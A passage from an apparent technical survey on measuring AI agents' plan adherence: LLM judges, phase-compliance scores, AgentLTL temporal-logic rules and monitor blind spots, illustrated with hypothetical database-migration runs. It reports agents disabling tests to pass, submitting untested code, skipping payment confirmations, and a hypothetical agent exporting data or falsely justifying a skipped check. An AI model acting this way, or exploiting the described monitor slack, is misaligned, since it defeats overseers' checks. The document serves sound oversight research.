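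The judge's kappa of 0.77 is far above the verifier's 0.31 and 0.34, but the gap doesn't prove that language models judge adherence better than rules do. The research agent labels its plans clearly, and its search component writes a new plan after at most four tool calls, so the judge often has only a short stretch to compare. The ALFWorld annotators had to give a single yes or no for a whole run, and they hardly agreed with each other. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same runs.

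The judge also caught 58 of the 65 failures to follow the plan that annotators had marked in these runs, among 281 marked errors of all kinds. Its precision was only 0.52, so nearly half of the failures it flagged were counted as false alarms. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to real errors that the annotators had missed. But the published rates add up exactly if only the 281 marked errors are counted: 58 caught, 7 missed, 163 correctly left alone and 53 flagged although the annotators had put them in other categories. If they calculated it this way, those 53 were real mistakes of another kind, such as a badly formed tool call, and the precision figure doesn't measure how often the judge raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. An owner would need to know that rate before relying on the judge.

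### Reasons, missing plans and new plans

A judge that reads the agent's reasoning can take the agent's explanations into account. Under Jia and colleagues' instructions, a run that departs from its plan can still get the top score if unforeseen outside events caused the departures and the agent justified them. A plausible explanation can also get a run a middle score. This makes sense when an agent works around a broken website. But in run 2, the agent could skip the backup check and write that the backup tool had reported no errors. That explanation might raise the score, although the backup would still be untested. When a person has approved the plan, the monitor should excuse a departure only if a record that the agent can't write to shows that the same person approved the change.

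*DeepEval*, a testing tool, extracts the plan from the agent's own reasoning. If it finds no plan, the run gets a perfect score of 1, according to DeepEval's *Plan Adherence*. An unexpected 1 usually means that the record doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so a monitor should report these runs separately.

One of DeepEval's modes does check for extra actions. It uses a model called Jev to judge whether the agent carried out every step in order, whether it did anything major outside the plan, and how strictly it followed the plan overall. The first question counts twice as much as each of the others. If clear answers count as 1 or 0, the export in run 4 scores 1 for order and 0 for staying within the plan, so its total is between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on the third answer. The default threshold is 0.5, so the export passes. The owner could raise the threshold or set a separate alert for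 the second question.

If the agent writes the plan, even a perfect judge of adherence will miss an unapproved step that the plan includes. Suppose the migration agent declares B C M V X D R, where X is the export, and then follows that plan exactly. Before the agent starts, the owner therefore needs to compare the declared plan with the one she approved. At that point X is one extra step in a list of seven, and no data has left the company.

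## Phase and order scores for a programming agent

Some agents get their plan from their developers. SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs in real software, tells the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code and test the result, but doesn't force it to follow these instructions. In *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, an updated version of *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely four models followed them: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Each model attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified under eight plan settings, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models also attempted a smaller set of harder bugs. Newer models may comply more or less, but the same scoring method would apply.

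### From commands to phases

A typical Devstral-small run contains about 180 actions, and a DeepSeek-R1 run about 20. To compare them with one plan, a program labels each action with a phase:

- *Navigate*: search for, open and read files.
- *Reproduce*: write new tests that fail because of the bug.
- *Patch*: edit the application's code.
- *Validate*: run those tests, or write new ones, to check the patch.

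The labels build on a method from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers and GPT-5 separately assigned phases to each kind of action, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. Many commands could belong to several phases, so the program also uses the file involved and the timing of the command. For example, a test run counts as part of finding the bug if it comes before the first patch, and as validation if it comes after.

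Under this timing rule, reproduction always comes before the first patch and validation always comes after it, so navigation is the only phase of the standard plan that an order score can detect as out of order.

The labels seem reliable. Liu and colleagues checked 320 actions that the program had treated as the first of their phase, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.99. People judging whole runs in the study of plans that agents declare reached only 0.35, since it's much harder to agree on whether an agent kept to its plan than on whether an action is a patch.

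But a correct label doesn't measure how well the agent did the step. In one of Liu, Chen and colleagues' examples, two failed edits count as patching, like the successful ones. Their rules also count editing a test file after a patch as validation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found that agents facing an obstacle they couldn't remove sometimes disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, which the labeling rules would also count as validation.

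### Coverage, order and fidelity

Liu and colleagues combine three scores, each between 0 and 1. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of those phases, and S the set of phases that occur in the run.

- Coverage = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order = LIS(i₁, …, i<sub>m</sub>) / m, where i<sub>k</sub> is the position at which the k-th planned phase first occurs.
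- Fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|, which falls as the run includes more kinds of unplanned phase.

LIS stands for *longest increasing subsequence*. Here it is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the order of the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>.

In the paper's example, an agent writes a reproduction test at step 1, first navigates at step 5, patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. The plan puts navigation before reproduction, so the first occurrences in plan order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence, such as 1, 8, 10, includes three of the four phases, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage and fidelity are both 1, which gives an overall compliance of 0.91.

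In another example, the agent navigates, patches and submits. Coverage is 2/4, and order is also 2/4 because m includes the missing phases. Compliance is 0.63. A skipped phase therefore lowers both coverage and order, while a phase in the wrong place lowers only order. Multiplying coverage by fidelity gives |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ ∪ S|, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance used for action sets, so the overall score combines a set comparison with an order score.

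With the geometric mean, a zero on any part makes the overall score zero, however high the other parts score. An agent that does nothing has a fidelity of 1, because it has done nothing unplanned, but its overall compliance is 0 rather than the 0.33 that an ordinary average would give.

Here are the scores for the six database migrations, with each planned step treated as a phase:

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
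|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: skips the backup check | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3: deletes before verifying | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 4: exports data | 1 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.95 |
| 5: deletes the wrong database | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6: deletes two days late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like dynamic time warping, the score penalizes runs 2, 3 and 4 but not the harmless repeat. However, the scores are still high enough that an owner who treated 0.9 as a good score would accept both the early deletion and the export.

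### Compliance and success

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between successful and unsuccessful runs if compliance were unrelated to success.

| Model | Behaviour under the standard plan | Runs with higher compliance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Followed the phases in order, but added many others | Successful | 0.00001 |
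| DeepSeek-R1 | Complied least, often skipping or reordering phases | Successful | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Added almost nothing (fidelity 0.99), but skipped or reordered phases | Successful | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skipped reproduction and added other phases | Unsuccessful | 0.285 |

Only Devstral-small shows a strong link between compliance and success. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini, the differences could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1's result passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but a standard correction for testing four models would require a p-value below 0.0125. Runs that ended early may also explain this result. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that many of DeepSeek-R1's runs stopped early because its replies weren't in the required format. Such a run misses the later phases and also fails to fix the bug, so low compliance would go with failure even if following the plan didn't help.

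GPT-5 mini tends to skip reproduction and go straight to the patch on easy bugs, where the description often includes the fault's location. On harder bugs it follows the plan more closely but also fails more often. Comparing all its runs without separating them by difficulty can therefore make compliance look useless or even harmful.

### Changes to the plan

All four models fixed fewer bugs when Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the models' instructions. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which mostly followed the usual workflow anyway, and larger for the DeepSeek models. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, on the same benchmark and found that describing a work process in the prompt made no measurable difference. A program that carried out the same process raised the share of bugs fixed by 14 to 22 percentage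 points. Newer models may have already learned the workflow well enough that a description adds little.

Removing a single phase from the plan could hurt performance more than removing the whole plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed noticeably fewer bugs without the instruction to reproduce the bug. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without the instruction to validate, since it normally uses tests to find mistakes in its own patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation, did only slightly worse without that instruction.

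Liu and colleagues also tried two longer plans. One added steps to run the software's existing tests at the start and the end. This barely affected the two models that already ran such tests, but DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, perhaps because long test reports early in the run distracted it. The other plan added a summary of the changes before submission, which had little effect on any model except DeepSeek-R1.

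DeepSeek-R1 wrote badly formed tool calls on 349 of the 500 bugs when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan added a summary. These runs mostly show a problem with the model's output format, so they are weak evidence about how it responds to a plan.

The reordered plan required the agent to patch the code before writing a reproduction test. Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway and lost marks for order. If the usual timing rule applied, even an agent that followed this plan would have lost marks, because a test written after the patch counts as validation, so the reproduction phase would seem to be missing. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one, but that difference is too small to mean much. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-V3's results were the same each time on only 323 of the 500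 bugs. On those 323, its success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the most useful change, and it led all four models to fix more bugs. DeepSeek-V3's compliance score rose, but the other models' scores stayed about the same, so the reminders helped in some way the compliance score doesn't measure. They may have kept the agents from exploring irrelevant parts of the software.

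On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have had in their training data, compliance was 13% lower on average across models and plan settings. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between navigating and patching without reaching validation. The comparison uses only 31 bugs, chosen from 266 because at least one model had fixed them under the standard plan. Compliance might have been even lower on the remaining bugs, which none of the models could fix. Selecting bugs this way also favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

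### High compliance with poor results

When the plan left out the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini covered 95% of the remaining phases. Its compliance was about the same on the bugs it fixed (0.88) as on those it didn't (0.87), and it fixed fewer bugs overall than with the standard plan.

Doing a step of a good plan badly can also be worse than skipping it. Without any plan, each model fixed some bugs it had failed to fix with the standard plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. Most of these differences disappeared when Liu and colleagues allowed for chance, but 4 to 16 bugs per model remained. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was faulty and the model kept changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect the models may have remembered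 some of these solutions from training.

Good work can lower an agent's fidelity score. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the software's existing tests, which can reveal whether a patch has broken something else. The standard plan doesn't mention these tests, so running them lowers the agents' scores. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the plan is incomplete.

### The untested last patch

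Suppose an agent navigates, reproduces the bug, patches the code, validates the patch and then patches the code again. The run contains all four phases and no others, and their first occurrences are in the right order, so compliance is 1, although the agent never tested the code it submitted.

One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The agent navigates at step 1, reproduces the bug at steps 2 and 3, patches at step 4 and validates at steps 5 to 7. It patches the code again at step 8 to handle special cases, then repeats the test at step 9. If it had stopped after step 8, it would still have had a perfect score, because coverage and order can't fall once every phase has occurred in the right order, which happens here at step 5.

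In the database example, a more dangerous version of the same sequence is B C M V M D R. The agent migrates the data, verifies it, migrates it again and then deletes the old copy. The compliance score is still 1, even though nobody has checked whether the second migration damaged the only copy left.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes real runs that failed after a successful test. In four attempts at the same bug, a MiniMax model found the faulty code, changed it, regenerated some files that depended on it and passed its own tests. In the attempts that failed, it then removed generated files while cleaning up, so the version it submitted wasn't the one it had tested.

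Scoring the last occurrence of each phase instead of the first would expose an untested final patch, but it would also penalise an agent for looking at the code again after testing it. The table compares both rules with an every-occurrence score, which is the length of the longest part of the run that follows plan order, allowing gaps and repeats, divided by the number of phases in the run.

| Phases in the run | First occurrence | Last occurrence | Every occurrence |
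|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, then patch | 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| The same, then patch and validate | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| The same, then navigate | 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

The every-occurrence score barely distinguishes an untested second patch (0.80) from a tested one (0.83). It also penalises repeated rounds of patching and testing. An agent that navigates, reproduces the bug and then completes ten such rounds would score only 0.59, although it tested every change.

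A narrower rule, requiring some validation after the last patch, works better here. *MetaCurate* (2026), a method for selecting good training examples for programming agents, similarly gives a run 2 points for verification if the agent successfully runs the relevant tests after its final edit, and deducts a point if it ran tests only before that edit. Chen and colleagues likewise check whether an agent that reports its work as verified ran a relevant test after its last change to the source code. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that successful runs almost always ended in validation, while unsuccessful ones often ended in navigation or patching.

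Requiring a validation at some point after every patch would add nothing to requiring one after the last patch, because a test after the last patch also comes after all the earlier ones. Requiring one before the next patch would be stricter, but it would flag an agent that sensibly edits three files and then tests them together. Irreversible steps need a stricter rule. In B C M V M D V R, the agent verifies the second migration only after deleting the old copy, so the owner should require a V between the latest M and any D.

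Even the narrower rule depends on what counts as a patch. The MiniMax clean-up would pass if the program classified deleting files as a general action, so it's safer to require a test after any change to the files that the agent submits. The rule also needs an exception for agents that can't run tests. In some of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent can edit the code but can't read the test files, so it should save the patch and report it as unverified.

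A late test may also be inadequate. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that an agent's own test can pass while the original bug remains. In its system, one agent writes the test and another repairs the code. The test stays fixed while the repair agent revises its patch, so the repair agent can't change the test to suit the patch.

### Repeated unplanned steps

Fidelity counts kinds of phase, so repeating a phase doesn't change it. With a four-phase plan, one unplanned kind of phase lowers fidelity to 4/5 and overall compliance to 0.93, whether it occurs once or fifty times. In the migration, an agent that exported the data fifty times would score 0.95, the same as in run 4. If it exported the data once and also read an unlisted log file, it would score 0.91, so a harmless extra step would lower the score more than 49 extra exports would.

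Counting every occurrence would correct this. Fidelity would then be the share of the run's steps that appear in the plan, which is 6/7 with one export and 6/56 with fifty. But this score has the same drawback as other scores divided by length, so an owner who cares about exports should limit the number of exports instead.

An unplanned step can also go undetected within a planned phase. Opening any file before the first patch counts as navigation, even if the file contains passwords, so the monitor also needs the file's name.

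### Blocking a submission

Liu, Chen and colleagues also used phases to monitor SWE-agent while it worked. If the agent tried to submit a patch without validating it, the monitor blocked the submission and sent the agent a message naming the phase it had skipped. It also interrupted agents that were repeating themselves or seemed stuck in one phase. The researchers tested the monitor on 86 runs that had still shown such problems when repeated.

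| Model | Runs | Plan violations without and with the monitor | Bugs fixed without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 52.9% → 17.6% | 11.8% → 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 73.9% → 17.4% | 8.7% → 21.7% |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 37.0% → 8.9% | 10.9% → 17.8% |

The gain in bugs fixed, from 9 to about 19 across the three models, is probably overstated. Without the monitor, a bug counted as fixed only if the agent fixed it in every repeated run, a stricter test than a single success. The monitor also broke up loops in almost every run, so the gain can't be credited to plan compliance alone. The fall in violations is more direct evidence that the warnings changed what the agents did. But the plan check lets agents return to earlier phases, so it probably wouldn't flag a patch made after the last validation.

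## Rule checks on tool-call records

A distance adds up differences, but some of the database owner's requirements are absolute. She wants no deletion before a verification, however closely the rest of the run matches her plan. Elkoussy and Perez designed their language AgentLTL for such requirements. A person writes rules about tool calls, and a program checks the record against each rule.

### Four rules in temporal logic

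AgentLTL records the name, arguments, result and position of each call. Its rules are based on *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds a few terms for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The weak until, W, means that one thing holds until another happens, or to the end of the run if the other never happens. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the owner could write these rules:

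- *Order*: ¬D W V. The agent doesn't delete the old copy until it has verified the new one.
- *Required calls*: F C. The agent checks the backup at some point.
- *Arguments*: G(D → target = old copy). Every deletion has the old copy as its target.
- *Grounding*: for every name or number e in the agent's report, e appears in the output of a tool.

AgentLTL also has ready-made predicates, which are easier to write but can be weaker. Before(V, D) compares only the first V with the first D, so the run B C M V M D R passes even though the agent never verified the second migration. CalledWith(D, old copy) is true if at least one deletion targeted the old copy, even if another destroyed a different database.

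The owner can write G(M → (¬D W V)) to require a new verification after every migration. This rule alone would allow D B C M V R, because the deletion comes before any migration, so she also needs ¬D W V.

A language model could also check such rules by reading the record, but Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that its accuracy falls as the events get further apart and the number of rules grows. They suggest using the language model only to label events in text, such as a greeting, and using logic to check the pattern of events. Small models used this way matched or beat much stronger models that judged the whole record.

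### The facts that each rule needs

These rules cover the five harmful migrations:

| Run | Rule | What the record must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2: skips the backup check | ¬D W C: no deletion until the agent has checked the backup | Tool names in order |
| 3: deletes before verifying | ¬D W V: no deletion until the agent has verified the new copy | Tool names in order |
| 4: exports data | G(B or C or M or V or D or R): no tools other than these six | The name of every tool, including in failed calls |
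| 5: deletes the wrong database | G(D → target = old copy) | The arguments of each deletion |
| 6: deletes two days late | After M, D must follow within 12 hours | The time of each call, and a clock that runs while the agent is idle |

The harmless repeat in run 1 breaks none of the rules. A run can still satisfy the rule for run 2 if its check found the backup damaged, so the owner should also require the check to return the right result, which AgentLTL records.

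AgentLTL can't express the rule for run 6 because it records each call's position in the run but not its time. It can limit the number of steps between two calls, but that doesn't catch the late run, where D still comes directly after V. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic with time windows. One of its rules allows an export only if someone consented less than 24 hours earlier, so the same export passes 12 hours after the consent and fails after 48.

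For run 6, a rule that looks back in this way would do harm, because it would block the deletion for being late and leave the old copy open even longer. The monitor should instead alert the owner when the deadline passes.

None of the three public collections of agent runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined had real timestamps, so they had to write their own logs to test the timed rules. In AgentDojo, one of the three, none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, because the user writes a single message at the start and can't approve later actions. In τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before it changes anything, 52.5% of the runs contained the user's permission before the change.

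One set of rules required earlier approval for risky actions such as payments, exports and deletions. Because the AgentDojo records contain no approvals, these rules flagged every risky action, firing in 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o agents and in 29.3% of harmless runs. A narrower rule for the banking tasks flagged only payments to people who didn't appear in the earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the same comparison across many models also favoured the narrower rule.

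### Rules that a prefix can settle

A live monitor needs to know whether a rule is already broken or only unfulfilled so far. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts: a prefix can satisfy or violate a rule, either for now or for good. These are the verdicts as run 3 unfolds:

| Rule | After B C M | After D | After V | After R, the end |
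|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬D W V: no deletion before a verification | satisfied for now | violated for good | violated for good | violated for good |
| F V: a verification must happen | violated for now | violated for now | satisfied for good | satisfied for good |
| G ¬X: no export | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for now | satisfied for good |

AgentLTL adds the agent's proposed call to the prefix and checks the extended prefix before the tool executes the call. It can enforce a rule during a run only if some prefix violates the rule in a way that no later call can repair. The early deletion violates ¬D W V in this way, so the monitor can stop it.

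No prefix of a run can violate F V, because the agent could still verify the copy in its next step. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules only after the run ends. The owner can make such a rule enforceable by adding a limit, for example by requiring the event within a set number of steps or before an irreversible action.

An agent can also reach a point where it can still satisfy either of two rules but not both. Suppose the owner requires a deletion but forbids any deletion after the report. If the agent sends the report before deleting anything, it can no longer obey both rules. AgentLTL's live check evaluates each rule separately, so it would not detect this until the end of the run.

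### The compliance score

For a finished run, AgentLTL combines the results into one number:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers and give every rule in a layer the same weight. The last column shows how many rules the migration might have.

| Layer | What its rules check | Weight per rule | Rules for the migration |
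|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Calls have the arguments given in the instructions | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | The whole sequence occurs in order | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Pairs of calls occur in order | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | The agent calls each tool the right number of times | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | Calls have exactly the right arguments, including computed values | 1 | 6 |

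The five pairs are neighbouring steps in the plan, and the seven counts are one call to each planned tool and none to X. The total weight is 55.

| Run | Broken rules | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1: verifies twice | The count for V | 0.945 |
| 2: skips the backup check | The sequence, two pairs, and the count and arguments for C | 0.718 |
| 3: deletes before verifying | The sequence and one pair | 0.873 |
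| 4: exports data | The count for X | 0.945 |
| 5: deletes the wrong database | The arguments for D, in layers 2 and 6 | 0.955 |
| 6: deletes two days late | None | 1 |

Elkoussy and Perez gave computed arguments a low weight because an early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong too, which would otherwise pull the score close to zero. But a weighted average, like a distance, can hide one grave violation. For example, a run that deletes the wrong database scores higher than one that verifies the right database twice. Each rule also counts for less as the owner adds more rules.

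AgentLTL reports the result of every rule as well as the total score. The owner can therefore mark some rules as critical and reject any run that breaks one, whatever its total score.

### Seven models with and without enforcement

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 templates, which are procedures with loops, branches and lists modelled on common work such as checking a set of records. In each of three settings, each model ran every template six times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 360 runs per setting. A correct run took 2 to 50 calls to the same kind of invented arithmetic tools used in training.

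In the first setting, the agent worked without enforcement. In the second, *block-and-warn*, the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, *soft-block*, the monitor kept blocking the call even if the agent repeated it, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Whole sequence in order, unaided | Compliance, unaided | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, unaided | Correct answers, block-and-warn |
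|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 11% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 69% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
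| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers fell for five of the seven. That share still rose by about two percentage points on average, because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez write that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures, but their figures for correct answers contradict this.

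With block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 66% of the whole-sequence checks, up from 15%, but its success on exact arguments fell from 96% to 76%. The warnings may have interrupted a way of working that broke the rules but usually gave the right answer.

Every model did worst on the rule for the order of the whole sequence, partly because a single missing call breaks it. Some agents also made calls in parallel that the procedure required one after another. The rules also come from a single correct trajectory, so even a harmless change of order can break them.

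The agents repeated a blocked call unchanged only about 2% of the time. For a deletion, even that is too often, because the second attempt would go through. AgentLTL has a stricter level that stops the run at the first violation, but the experiments didn't use it. Stopping can also do damage. If the monitor ends the migration halfway through M, part of the customer data may be on the new server and the rest only on the old one. Elkoussy and Perez say the right response depends on the task and may be to undo earlier steps or ask a person.

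### Gains from training on the rules

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to fine-tune their small Qwen model. On the full benchmark, the model's compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. The average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model often repeated calls without making progress.

The improvement carried over to new tasks. On two kinds of procedure that the model hadn't trained on, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. When the tools had unfamiliar names, they rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. But only half of the reward came from the rules, and there was no comparison with a model trained without them, so it's unclear how much the rules contributed. The model also got worse at one kind of nested loop, solving one of seven problems after training, compared with six before.

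### Answers that contain nothing to check

A separate experiment tested grounding. Three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. An answer passed if every file path, function name and other identifier in it came from a file the agent had opened.

With ordinary instructions, the two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but none of their correct answers passed the rule check. The models may have relied on memory or on lists of file names, which didn't count as evidence. The rule was also strict, since one unsupported name was enough to fail a long answer.

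Elkoussy and Perez then told the models to use only what they had read in the files, or say they didn't know. More answers passed, but 92% of those from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B were refusals. A refusal contains no names, so it can't contain an unsupported one. Likewise, a migration report containing only "all done" would pass even if the agent had done nothing. So the owner should also require the report to include facts such as the number of records moved.

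### What the rules leave open

AgentLTL builds on DECLARE, a system for managing business processes that Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented in 2007. A DECLARE model permits everything that its rules don't forbid, unlike a Petri net, which permits only the sequences it describes. In their hotel example, staff must eventually bill every room-service order, but they can put several orders on one bill. Another rule requires the hotel to charge guests who check out, but no rule requires payment if a guest leaves without checking out.

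Pesic and colleagues accept such gaps because real work includes exceptions. Their system also has optional rules, an early form of block-and-warn. Breaking an optional rule only produces a warning, and each one has an importance level from 1 to 10. They left deadlines for future work, and AgentLTL doesn't have them either.

For the migration, the list of permitted tools closes much but not all of the gap. An agent could still attach the customer data to its report using only the six permitted tools. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), enforcement can't recover a condition that the policy's author left out.

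A written rule may also mean something different from what its author intended. Suppose the owner turns "after migrating, verify the new copy" into G(M → F V). Run 3 satisfies this rule even though the agent deletes the old copy before verifying the new one, because the rule only requires verification to happen eventually. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested learners and researchers on LTL and found that they made the most errors when translating English into formulas.

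Language models can write the formulas instead, but they have the same difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the formulas models write usually have correct syntax but often don't express the intended meaning. None of the studies reported a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

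## Which deviations each measure misses

The table compares the measures on the six migrations. A higher number means a greater distance from the approved plan, B C M V D R. For measures that give a perfect run a score of 1, the table shows the difference between the run's score and 1. A failed match counts as 1.

The row for transitions uses the score from *Beyond Task Success*, which combines the share of planned transitions that occurred with the share of the run's transitions that were planned. Run 4 has six transitions and includes four of the five planned ones, so its score is 2 × 4/(5 + 6), or 0.73, which is 0.27 below a perfect score.

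| Measure | 1: verifies twice | 2: skips backup check | 3: deletes early | 4: exports data | 5: wrong database | 6: two days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance, half an edit for a wrong argument | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edit distance, owner's weights | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Alignment cost | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transitions | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
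| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete Fréchet distance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action set | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal links | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 |
| State set | 0 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| In-order match, with arguments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Phase compliance | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentLTL compliance | 0.055 | 0.282 | 0.127 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0 |

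No measure scores all five harmful runs higher than the harmless repeat in run 1. Only edit distance with the owner's weights and causal-link distance can score all of runs 2 to 5 higher than the repeat, and both rely on the owner's judgement. Of the other eleven measures, nine score the wrong deletion in run 5 no higher than the repeat, and the remaining two, state sets and the in-order match, do the same for the export in run 4.

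The measures also rank the departures differently. Levenshtein distance, alignment, transitions and dynamic time warping rank the early deletion above the skipped backup check, while causal links, state sets and both compliance scores rank the skipped check higher. An institution that reviews only its highest-scoring runs would therefore review different runs depending on the measure.

### Six kinds of change

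| Kind of change | Measures that can leave it at zero | Check that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Action sets, any-order match, plain optimal transport | A rule that V must come before D |
| Timing | Every measure in the table above | Timestamps, and a clock that runs while the agent is idle |
| Repetition | Time warping, Fréchet distance, action and state sets, in-order match, phase compliance | A limit on the number of calls to each tool |
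| Arguments | Every measure that uses only tool names | A comparison of each target with the approved one |
| Effects | Measures that compare calls, and state sets that omit the relevant fact | Readings from the database and the network |
| Importance of a step | None, but most measures give a critical step no extra weight | A separate rule for each critical step |

A timing rule needs both an earliest and a latest time. The owner wants the deletion in the evening, and if her staff use the old copy during the day, deleting it at noon also departs from the plan. A rule that only requires D within 12 hours of M would allow the noon deletion.

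A call can match the plan in tool, arguments and time but not have the planned effect. If the backup tool reports success but writes an empty file, every measure based on calls still counts B as done. A monitor can detect the problem only by checking the file or the result of C.

### Blind spots and slack

A measure can miss any number of deviations that fall in its blind spot. Dynamic time warping, for example, gives a distance of 0 whether the agent verifies the new copy twice or two hundred times in a row. The threshold limits slack, which is deviation that the measure counts but that is too small to raise an alarm. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when the edit distance, divided by the length of the longer record, exceeds 0.1. The agent can leave out five steps (5/50 = 0.1) or add five (5/55 ≈ 0.09) without raising an alarm, but leaving out or adding a sixth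 would raise one.

This monitor allows any five changes to the plan. A run that adds five verifications passes, and so does one that adds five exports. A run that leaves out five of the plan's 50 steps gets the same score whichever five it omits, even if one of them is the backup check.

Lowering the threshold reduces slack but doesn't remove a blind spot. Removing one requires another field in the record or another measure. The owner can also choose where to allow slack. With her weights and a threshold of 1, an agent can add ten verifications without raising an alarm, but a single data export raises one. *CORE*, a set of five metrics for agents' tool calls, reports the rate of harmful calls separately from the correctness of the path.

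*Beyond Task Success* contains a real example of slack. The study tested 18 models on a payment system in which several agents hand work to each other. The plan for a checkout has ten transitions, including a return to the user for confirmation before the payment. When users wrote something direct, such as "Process my payment", ten of the models sometimes skipped the confirmation. A run that skipped it had eight of the ten planned transitions and no unplanned ones, so it scored 88.9% and would pass a threshold of 85%.

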